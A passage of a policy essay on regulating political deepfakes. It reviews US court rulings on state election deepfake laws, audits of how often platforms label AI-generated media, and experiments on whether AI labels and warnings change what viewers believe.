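| Hawaii, Act 191 | People who distribute deceptive election adverts | Unconstitutional (January 2026); the state settled |
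| Montana, SB 25 | People who use deepfakes in election communications | Preliminary order (September 2026) that protects only the plaintiffs |
| Minnesota, 2023 election law | People who share deepfakes to influence an election | Still enforceable; challengers failed for procedural reasons |

### What a state has to prove

A law that applies to speech because of its topic or message has to pass strict scrutiny. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest, such as fair elections, and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. If the evidence on whether a less restrictive measure would work is evenly balanced, the state loses.

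Falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. States can punish defamation and fraud, but usually only if they cause actual harm, whereas many deepfake laws apply as soon as harm is likely.

The First Amendment also restricts compelled speech, which is speech the government requires. A compulsory notice on a comedy sketch changes the sketch, so courts treat it much like a restriction on what the comedian may say. They are more lenient about factual notices in commercial advertising and disclosures of who paid for a campaign advert. Much of the argument over deepfake labels is about which of these they resemble.

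Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It also overrides conflicting state laws. A campaign that makes a fake clip of a mayor gets no protection for it, but the platform that hosts the clip does. A neighbour who reposts the clip is often protected too, because the statute also covers users. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied Section 230 to a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article. The mayor may therefore have no defamation claim against the people who spread the clip furthest.

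### California's law for publishers

AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing digitally made or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such media could sue. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody that Elon Musk shared, sued, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) on 29 August 2025. Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections, citing robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and permitted fakes that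 helped one. Under such a rule, a fabricated confession by the mayor could lead to a lawsuit, but a fabricated clip of the mayor rescuing a child could not.

The judge also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might attract some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to do harm. The state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody broke the law.

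California argued that the law didn't cover satire because satire does not pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez answered that people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that the state had earlier said a voter might believe the Harris parody. The state also compared its disclaimer to campaign finance disclosures, but Mendez thought the comparison failed for creative work, because "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke" and text of the required size would often have filled the screen.

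Kohls had voluntarily described the video as a parody, so the dispute was about who chooses the wording, size and position of the notice. Mendez considered deleting the size requirement and still rejected the rule, because it would have required labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive. He contrasted this with a general duty to label deceptive content. He did not say that such a duty would be lawful, and it would still face the objection to compelled speech.

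The order stops California from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the named plaintiffs. Another comedian could cite its reasoning, but a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

### Hawaii's law without a satire exception

Act 191 made it a crime to distribute deceptive digital election adverts in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The ban applied from February to the general election in even-numbered years. Distributors could avoid liability by including a disclaimer, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who had edited existing footage also had to cite the original.

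The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, sued before posting anything the law might cover. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which would read "Satire and parody require labels". On 30 January 2026, in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down, quoting Mendez's sentence about killing the joke. Park also considered the law far too broad. The state's lawyer had conceded that it covered a direct message seen by one person, and this breadth counted against the law in court, though it would help against private deception.

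To sue, the plaintiffs had to show that the law might apply to them. The satirists therefore stressed how often people had mistaken their work for news, while the state insisted that no reasonable viewer would believe it. Park accepted the satirists' account, as Mendez had. The satirists won partly by showing that their jokes sometimes deceive people, which suggests that a law would struggle to separate satire from deception by looking at its effect.

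The experts disagreed about counter-speech, or answering false speech with more speech. Hawaii's expert said deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too fast to correct. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written falsehoods have the same advantages, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. Park concluded that targeted counter-speech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative". Because Hawaii had the burden of proof, this conclusion is weaker than a finding that corrections work.

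The state had a weaker argument against voter education as an alternative. Its expert agreed that education helps people identify deepfakes and objected mainly that it costs more than a ban, but the First Amendment doesn't allow a state to restrict speech to save money.

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary over an overly broad law. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* reports that the political scientist Danny de Gracia had defended the law, writing that labels would not seriously inconvenience The Babylon Bee. His claim is plausible for articles on a well-known satirical site, but less so for a deadpan video with a notice across it. Hawaii settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case summary by Alliance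 Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

### Montana's mailers

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, restricts deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* compares a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something on video. The bill's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, says it "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*.

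The case concerned paper mailers in which Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the committee Accountability in State Government added pride flags and buttons to real photographs of candidates. The text accused the candidates of using taxpayers' money for a "woke agenda", according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices under a law whose penalties include up to two years in prison.

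Just before a hearing on 21 August 2026, the commissioner accepted that the mailers were satire and said the complaints should be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. The concession is generous, since a voter could easily have thought the candidates had posed with the flags.

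The case continued, and on 16 September Judge Susan Watters ordered the state not to enforce the law against Bartel and the committee. Lutey (2026) explains in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the earlier complaints and the commissioner's response gave them good reason to fear enforcement during the general election. Watters thought the law probably violated the First Amendment, partly because of its exceptions for satire and parody, but she did not block it for everyone, citing a recent Supreme Court decision that limits such orders. The attorney general's office said that Montanans "deserve to know when they're being deceived" and that it was considering its next steps, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*.

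### Why protecting satire is difficult

Satirists brought the successful cases against publication rules in California and Hawaii, although people who favour such rules often argue that they protect satirists better than refusals by an AI model would. In Montana, the state said that the plaintiffs' mailers were satire. Hawaii's law had no exception for satire, so it covered jokes. California's exception required a label, which was compelled speech. Montana's exceptions counted against its law, presumably because they made the state treat some messages better than others.

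In one respect, these defeats support rules at publication. A satirist whom a state orders to add a label can go to court and win, while one whom OpenAI refuses on its own initiative has no constitutional claim, because the First Amendment restrains governments but not private companies. However, the more reliably satirists win, the less a state can use the same kind of law against the rival's helper.

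### California's law for platforms

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let people report deceptive election content, to respond to reports within 36 hours, and to remove or label content that met the statutory definition. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's response could sue for a court order. On 5 August 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the entire law, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

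The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, so it leaves open whether the First Amendment would also protect platforms from the duties AB 2655 imposes.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed on 11 March, sets out the state's main arguments in order to rebut them:

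- California says that the law leaves platforms no choice about covered content, so it does not treat them as publishers. X replies that Section 230 exists precisely to stop states from taking that choice away.
- California says that platforms need not monitor what users post. X replies that Section 230 also protects decisions to remove or edit posts, and that the law does require platforms to find copies of content they have already identified.
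- California says that the duty is simply to obey the law. X replies that any state could then avoid Section 230 by putting its demands in a statute.

X's last reply is convincing. California's first argument also understates how much judgement the law required. A platform would have had to decide within 36 hours whether a reasonable person would believe a clip, and wrongly leaving one up could bring a lawsuit. Suppose defending a suit costs $10,000 and leaving up a doubtful clip has a 1% chance of causing one. Leaving the clip up then costs the platform $100 on average, far more than most posts earn in advertising, so the platform has a strong incentive to remove or label it even if it is lawful satire.

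Section 230 limits the states more than it limits Congress, which imposed a removal duty for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, Littau suggests amending Section 230 so that platforms could be liable for ignoring reports of content that breaks their own rules. A state would then not have to define deception, but a platform could reduce its liability by writing weaker rules.

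### Minnesota's law and the question of standing

Minnesota bans people from sharing deepfakes to influence an election. X challenged the law in 2025. The court paused X's constitutional claims while an earlier case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, was on appeal, but let the company's Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

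In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim because X had not shown that the law threatened it, and so lacked standing. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had produced no evidence that it knowingly shared deepfakes intending to influence an election, and had presented itself as indifferent to its users' motives. The intent requirement thus defeated X's claim, but it also means that the law imposes little on an ordinary platform.

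The appeal in *Kohls v. Ellison* failed on 9 February 2026. The court refused to block Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes because Mary Franson, a state representative, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional. X's paused claims could now resume.

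### What the courts would allow instead

Mendez and Park both pointed to defamation, privacy and copyright law. Mendez also suggested narrower election laws, which might cover lies that actually interfere with voting or false statements about when and where to vote. Hawaii already bans the second kind. Another possibility is to allow only harmed candidates to sue.

Defamation law fits the mayor clip well because the clip falsely shows the mayor admitting to a crime. As a public official, the mayor would have to prove that the person responsible knew the clip was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. That should be easy to prove against someone who fabricated the confession, if the mayor can find them. But Stewart told First Amendment Watch that campaign defamation suits usually settle or disappear after the vote, and serve mainly to publicise a denial. Fraud law is less useful because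 a misled voter hasn't lost money or property.

A denial also needs someone to report it. Littau doubts that counter-speech still works in small races, pointing to the loss of 2,500 American newspapers since 2005. Journalists quickly explained the Harris parody to a national audience, but a town without a newspaper may have nobody to investigate the mayor's supposed bribe.

Ball's proposal to penalise people who distribute digital replicas with malicious or deceptive intent may need changing too. Mendez read *Alvarez* to mean that intent to deceive alone does not remove First Amendment protection. A law that followed Ball's other advice, to wait for harm and then pursue the person responsible, would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

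### California's law on marking

California's AI Transparency Act regulates AI providers rather than the people who post. Amendments signed in October 2025 delayed its start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, when the EU's transparency duties also began to apply. Providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users must put machine-readable marks in AI-made images, video and audio, offer a free detector, and give users the option of adding a visible label.

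From 1 January 2027, the amendments require large platforms to check uploads for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to include provenance data in recordings.

Under this law, the satirist and the rival would both get a marked clip of the mayor, but neither would have to show viewers a label, so the law avoids the dispute over whether a label ruins the joke. It also applies whether a picture shows the mayor or a sunset, so a court is less likely to find that it discriminates by topic or viewpoint.

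A provider could still object to compelled speech. Mendez and Park cited a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, under which even a transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. California could answer that a mark is closer to a commercial notice, because it is a company's factual statement about its own product. Mendez also cited a ruling against a warning that would have covered 20% of an advert, whereas an invisible watermark covers none of the picture. Anonymous satirists might separately object that a unique identifier in a file could help someone trace them.

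Stewart and Littau expected compulsory labels to survive a constitutional challenge, and Stewart compared them to notices of who sponsored a political advert. The California and Hawaii rulings count against that prediction for visible labels on satire, but they are a much weaker objection to the pair's other proposal, that AI companies watermark files at creation.

Section 230 probably gives providers little protection, since a company whose model generates a picture of the mayor has at least helped to create it. Platforms have a better argument against their 2027 duties, because those duties concern how platforms present other people's posts. But the duties don't require a platform to judge whether a clip is true, harmful or funny, so they interfere less with its editorial decisions than AB 2655 did.

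### Duties to refuse

A state that ordered providers to refuse realistic fakes of candidates would face at least the objections that defeated AB 2839. Such a rule would stop the satirist from making the clip at all, and Mendez criticised California for trying to stifle speech before it occurred or harmed anyone. These objections don't apply when a provider refuses voluntarily, as several already do for some political images.

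Sexual images are different. Stewart notes that courts have generally accepted laws against "revenge porn" because those laws protect privacy. Minnesota has gone further by banning tools that make AI nudes of real people. The law passed with only one vote against it. xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged the ban in court on 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), the company alleged mainly financial harm.

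The court refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction in early September. In the second ruling, Judge Donovan Frank reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). That reasoning concerns the company's delay of nearly 12 weeks after the law was enacted, not whether a state may require a generator to refuse. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the state can fine companies under the ban while the case continues.

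## How often platforms label AI-generated media

Outside China and India, platforms have labelled AI-made posts mostly because they promised to. The EU only encourages most platforms to label them, and a federal court struck down California's attempt to require labels.

### What the platforms promised

Platforms made most of their promises to label AI-generated media in 2024. Indicator's *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025) quotes executives of Meta, LinkedIn and Google saying they wanted to help people recognise AI-made content or understand how it was made. In May 2024 TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label posts by reading Content Credentials, according to Fortune (2024).

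According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use the standard to label video, but Meta and Pinterest mentioned only images. Twitter belonged to the coalition behind the standard until Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. The table adds what TikTok and YouTube have announced about their own detection:

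| Platform | What uploaders must declare | Marks it says it reads | Its own detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio, but not images | Those from Meta's tools, and industry-standard signals | None named |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | Those from its own tools, and Content Credentials | Detection models |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | Those from its own tools, and Content Credentials | Since May 2026 |
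| X | Nothing in general | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |

Pinterest reads metadata and has also built classifiers to detect AI images that lack obvious markers, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies.

People who fail to declare AI content usually risk little. Gao and colleagues found only a few platforms that do more than add the missing label. One exception is X, which since March 2026 has cut paid creators off from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes how narrow this is, since the rule covers no other creators and no other subjects. (Chinese authorities, by contrast, removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content, according to OECD's *China Removes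 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).)

Some uploaders can also remove a label the platform has added. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that creators who think YouTube's detection system made a mistake can change the disclosure themselves, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or its Content Credentials identify it as fully AI-generated. The rival's helper could therefore strip the metadata from the mayor clip and, if YouTube still labeled it, remove the label.

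### Indicator's two audits

In October 2025, Indicator reported that it had published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which should be the easiest kind to recognise. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool, 17 months after its promise about Content Credentials. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

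The Washington Post got a worse result that month when it posted one video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to find out. All eight removed the Content Credentials. One video can't establish a rate for any platform, and Meta and Pinterest hadn't promised to label video. But removing the credentials does harm beyond the first platform, because anyone who downloads the clip and reposts it elsewhere posts a file without that metadata.

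For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google's generators were adding Content Credentials more consistently.

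According to IPTC, LinkedIn missed only the files made with Meta's tools, and Pinterest missed only those made with Google's. If each company's tools made about a third of the files, that probably explains why both platforms scored 67%. LinkedIn would have scored 100% in an audit that used only ChatGPT and zero in one that used only Meta AI. A platform's score therefore depends heavily on which generators the tester chooses.

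Both audits also tested an easy case, because the journalists posted their own files and weren't trying to evade the labels. In the second audit, they used tools from three large companies that mark their output. Platforms would presumably label fewer of a deceiver's posts. The audits don't show what share of the AI posts in an ordinary feed have labels, because nobody knows how many of those posts come from these three companies.

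### Uploads after the EU duties began

On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's transparency duties began to apply, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test with ten generators. They asked each for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street, and posted the resulting nine images and eight videos on four platforms. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

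| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be chance, even with only 17 files. In March it seemed to ignore Content Credentials, but by September it labelled every file from Google, OpenAI and Grok, all of which contained Content Credentials. Six of its 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, where a viewer scrolling past won't see them. YouTube's result is much less certain because only eight videos were tested. Its true labelling rate for files like these could be from about 31% to 86%.

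X seems to have improved as well. In March, Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) tested one image each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and X labelled only the one from ChatGPT. In September, X labelled every file from those three companies but none from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma or Meta.

Unmarked files account for only 5 of the 23 missed labels. Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable mark, and the two that didn't both came from Luma. In the other 18 misses, the provider had marked the file and nobody had tampered with it, but the platform still showed no label.

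Platforms labelled 34 of the 52 marked uploads, or 65%. This is a rough estimate of the share of surviving marks that platforms read and display, compared with 50% in the earlier example. The estimate may be a little too high, because Instagram and YouTube may have labelled some of the marked files using evidence other than machine-readable marks. They must sometimes use such evidence, since each labelled a Luma file.

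### Posts that other people made

Auditing real posts is harder because researchers first have to recognise the AI-made ones, including those without labels. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined top search results on TikTok and Instagram. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI content on TikTok had no label in the first round of data collection and 41% had none in the second. On Instagram, 10 of 13 AI posts had no label.

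Later that summer the group avoided most of the problem of recognising AI content by following accounts that posted almost nothing else. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) covers 43,798 posts from 354 such accounts on TikTok. Of these posts, 55% had neither a label nor a disclosure in the caption. TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38%, so the people running the accounts made nearly all the disclosures. Of the accounts, 10% labelled their AI posts consistently and 29.6% never did. The researchers found the accounts through TikTok's recommendations to a user in Italy, so the figures don't represent the whole platform.

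To find AI content that could do more damage, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched four platforms in late August 2026 for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. Using the European Commission's definition, they classed 43 as deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels, whether the platform or the creator had added it. Because the sample of deepfakes is so small, the true rate for such posts could be between about 20% and 48%. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, so at least some of the unlabeled ones were widely viewed.

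The researchers classified a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they judged real or unclear had an AI label, so either the platforms recognised fakes that three specialists couldn't, or the platforms mislabelled real footage.

Only 33% of real deepfakes carried labels, about half the rate for the test uploads. If platforms display about 65% of the marks they receive, at most about half of the deepfakes arrived with a readable mark. The actual share was probably lower, since creators added some of the labels themselves. The other deepfakes had lost their marks or never had any. Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found with words such as "madewithai", whose creators were open about using AI.

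### Why marked posts go unlabelled

One cause is that generators and platforms don't use the same formats. Meta is on the steering committee of the coalition behind Content Credentials, yet Indicator found in March that Meta's own generator didn't seem to add them. It uses IPTC's metadata field instead. IPTC recommends that every generator use both formats, but some platforms would still miss files in formats they accept. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials. In September it labelled files from Google and Grok that contained them, but it missed both files from OpenAI and one from Runway.

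Some generators used to add no marks to their output. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. A video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site in September 2026 did contain credentials. Grok's images had no credentials in March, according to Roboin, but had them by September.

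An honest user can also lose a mark by accident. Indicator found in March that labelling depended partly on the device the journalist used to upload a file. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video on a laptop before posting it elsewhere stripped the metadata. Platforms also strip metadata, on a larger scale. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original metadata was gone, although Google's and OpenAI's tools could still find their companies' signals. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to files it had labelled.

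A platform may also read a mark without showing users the result. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Better metadata won't change this, because it is the company's choice.

Platforms have little incentive to label AI-generated media, because they rarely face consequences for a missing label and a wrong one annoys their users. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real pictures after minor edits or even a crop, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). Meta switched to the vaguer "AI Info". Mantzarlis concludes that platforms accept missing many AI posts and leave disclosure to users. Creators who expect a label to reduce their audience also have a reason not to disclose. YouTube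 has tried to reassure them by stating that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings.

### Three billion labels

Platforms prefer to publish the total number of items they have labelled. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. AFP's *AI content to get warning labels under new rules* (2026) mentions this figure as an example of how technology companies were preparing for their duties under EU rules.

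That total is a small share of uploads. Khusoko (2026) reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies about 37 billion uploads in three months. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) gave a total of 1.3 billion labelled videos in November 2025, so the company added about 1.7 billion labels in the following eight months. If uploads continued at the same pace, people uploaded about 98 billion videos in that time, and labels covered roughly 1.7% of them.

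Whether 1.7% is good depends on how much of TikTok is AI-made. If 2% of uploads were AI-made, most of them (87%) carried labels. If 10% were AI-made, about one in six did. TikTok hasn't said which figure is closer, and may not know. The total also includes labels that creators added themselves. It would keep growing even if the labelling rate fell, as long as people posted enough additional AI content.

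Official data don't show how often platforms label AI-generated media. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to search it for decisions to add a label. Of the four platforms, only Instagram and X seem to tag decisions about synthetic media. Of the decisions Instagram tagged this way, 99.97% were to remove a post or show it to fewer people.

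### What happened when journalists complained

Unlabelled fakes can reach large audiences before a platform acts. The Star (2025) reported that a TikTok video with no AI label got more than 3 million views in a few days. It featured what sounded like President Trump berating his cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein.

Platforms often act quickly once a reporter asks about a post. Riya Ulan, a model based in Malaysia, found that an account had put an AI-generated face on her body and reposted her videos. One altered video got 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram. Ulan reported the account to both platforms several times, but they left the content up. After the BBC sent TikTok examples of unlabelled AI accounts that directed viewers to sexual content, the company banned 20 of them within days, including the one that had used Ulan's videos. It also labelled a number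 of videos. The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation* reports that Meta said it was investigating, and that nine of the Instagram accounts later seemed to have disappeared.

Other newsrooms had similar experiences:

- TikTok removed 23 racist AI videos after The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) contacted it. The Bureau had found 11 accounts that posted such videos while selling products through TikTok's shop.
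- It also removed accounts with AI-generated doctors after the fact-checkers at Science Feedback reported them. Two videos from one of the accounts had more than 14 million views.
- YouTube banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money after Indicator reported on fake court cases in February 2026.

Journalists chose these cases because they expected a story, so the cases can't show how platforms treat an ordinary complaint. Ulan's experience is some evidence that ordinary complaints do worse, since TikTok acted on the same account once the BBC asked about it. Most of the responses were removals rather than labels. TikTok cited its rules on impersonation in the doctors' case, and its rules on using people's likenesses without permission and promoting sexual services in the BBC's. A missing AI label might not have been enough to get those accounts banned.

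Removing an account may not stop the person behind it. Stanusch and colleagues followed an account that posted fake news footage and got more than 85 million views before disappearing in October 2025. Its owner had at least two others. Another account, which specialised in AI videos of explosions and disasters, seemed to return under a new name within weeks.

### Whether legal duties have helped

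People who want duties at publication can reply that the audits support a legal requirement to label, because most of these failures happened under voluntary schemes. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator in March that its results confirmed that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. A defender of voluntary schemes could answer that four of the five platforms had improved in five months without being forced to.

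The September results fit both views. Instagram and TikTok labelled a much larger share of uploads than in March, and more generators were adding marks. The EU's duties had just begun to apply, but companies had also been working on labels for other reasons. YouTube, for example, introduced its detection system in May, and the share with labels rose sharply among the newest YouTube posts in the sample. The two tests also used different tools, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of files.

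Labelling was not entirely voluntary in Europe either. The Digital Services Act's duty to reduce systemic risks had applied to the largest platforms for two years when Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok itself labelled 1.38% of AI posts. That duty is vague enough for platforms to meet in many ways, and it evidently didn't produce consistent labels.

More marking by providers would do little for uploads like those in the September test, because nearly every file already had a mark. If Luma had also marked its two files, and platforms had labelled them at the same 65% rate as the others, about 39 of the 59 uploads would have been labelled instead of 36. Most of the remaining failures happened at platforms, which the AI Act doesn't require to label other people's posts. Better marking could help more with deepfakes in real feeds, which more often lack a mark.

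Providers don't always comply immediately with a clear duty, either. Those that Indicator found lacking public detectors in August seemed to be breaching California's law, which gave existing systems no grace period.

All of this evidence comes from the first two months of the new duties, before the EU's grace period for existing generators ended on 2 December. California's provenance duties for large platforms start on 1 January 2027. Repeating the September test in California after that date would show fairly directly whether a legal duty changes how often platforms label AI-generated media, because the generators already mark most of the files.

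## Whether labels and reduced reach limit the effect of a fabrication

Even if publishers and platforms met their duty to visibly label every AI-made post, the fifth premise would hold only if the labels changed what people believe or do. Experiments suggest that labels lower belief modestly and change behaviour less.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

A label can describe how a post was made ("AI-generated") or warn that it may do harm ("misleading"). *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post with a label, and everyone later rated how much they believed the post's claim.

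Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. An effect of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. The wording made some difference. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.34.

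The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post. This is plausible, because someone may share the mayor clip to annoy the mayor's supporters without believing it. Labels that didn't mention AI did reduce intended sharing in the first experiment. The EU's label and Meta's "AI Info" both describe how content was made, so they resemble the wording that had the least effect.

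A German experiment found no such difference between wordings. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had happened. The label "AI-generated" reduced perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations and "misleading" reduced it by 0.28. However, the small print under "misleading" also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared a process label with a combined one.

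Labels do even less when a message persuades by argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that the author was an AI model, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing. The AI label did not significantly reduce the messages' effect on policy support. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label on a policy article made readers consider the article less accurate and less interesting, but did not significantly change their support for the policy.

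These results are weaker evidence about deepfakes. An argument for a tax is equally sound whoever wrote it, but a recording of a confession is worthless as evidence if the confession never took place. So a label should matter much more for the mayor clip.

### A bribery confession with a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a case very close to the mayor clip. Participants watched a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others a face-swapped deepfake, and some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A later experiment used a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants.

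The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

In a control version of the bribe video, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, and 10.4% of viewers thought the official guilty based on the video. The deepfake added about 76 percentage points to that figure without a warning and 37 with one, so the warning removed roughly half of its effect. The groups were small, however. The 47.1% who thought him guilty despite a warning were 16 people out of 34, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%.

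In the first experiment, 52 people saw the deepfake after a warning and agreed that it was fake, yet 28 of them still used it to conclude that the official was guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the video's remaining influence. A better explanation may be that participants, who knew the official wasn't real, treated the video as a clue to the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Voters who know the mayor have other evidence to go on, though some of them will already want to believe the worst.

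The second row shows that a false warning on a genuine confession cut the share of people who relied on the confession by about 24 percentage points. The mayor's ally would hope for this effect when declaring real footage AI-made.

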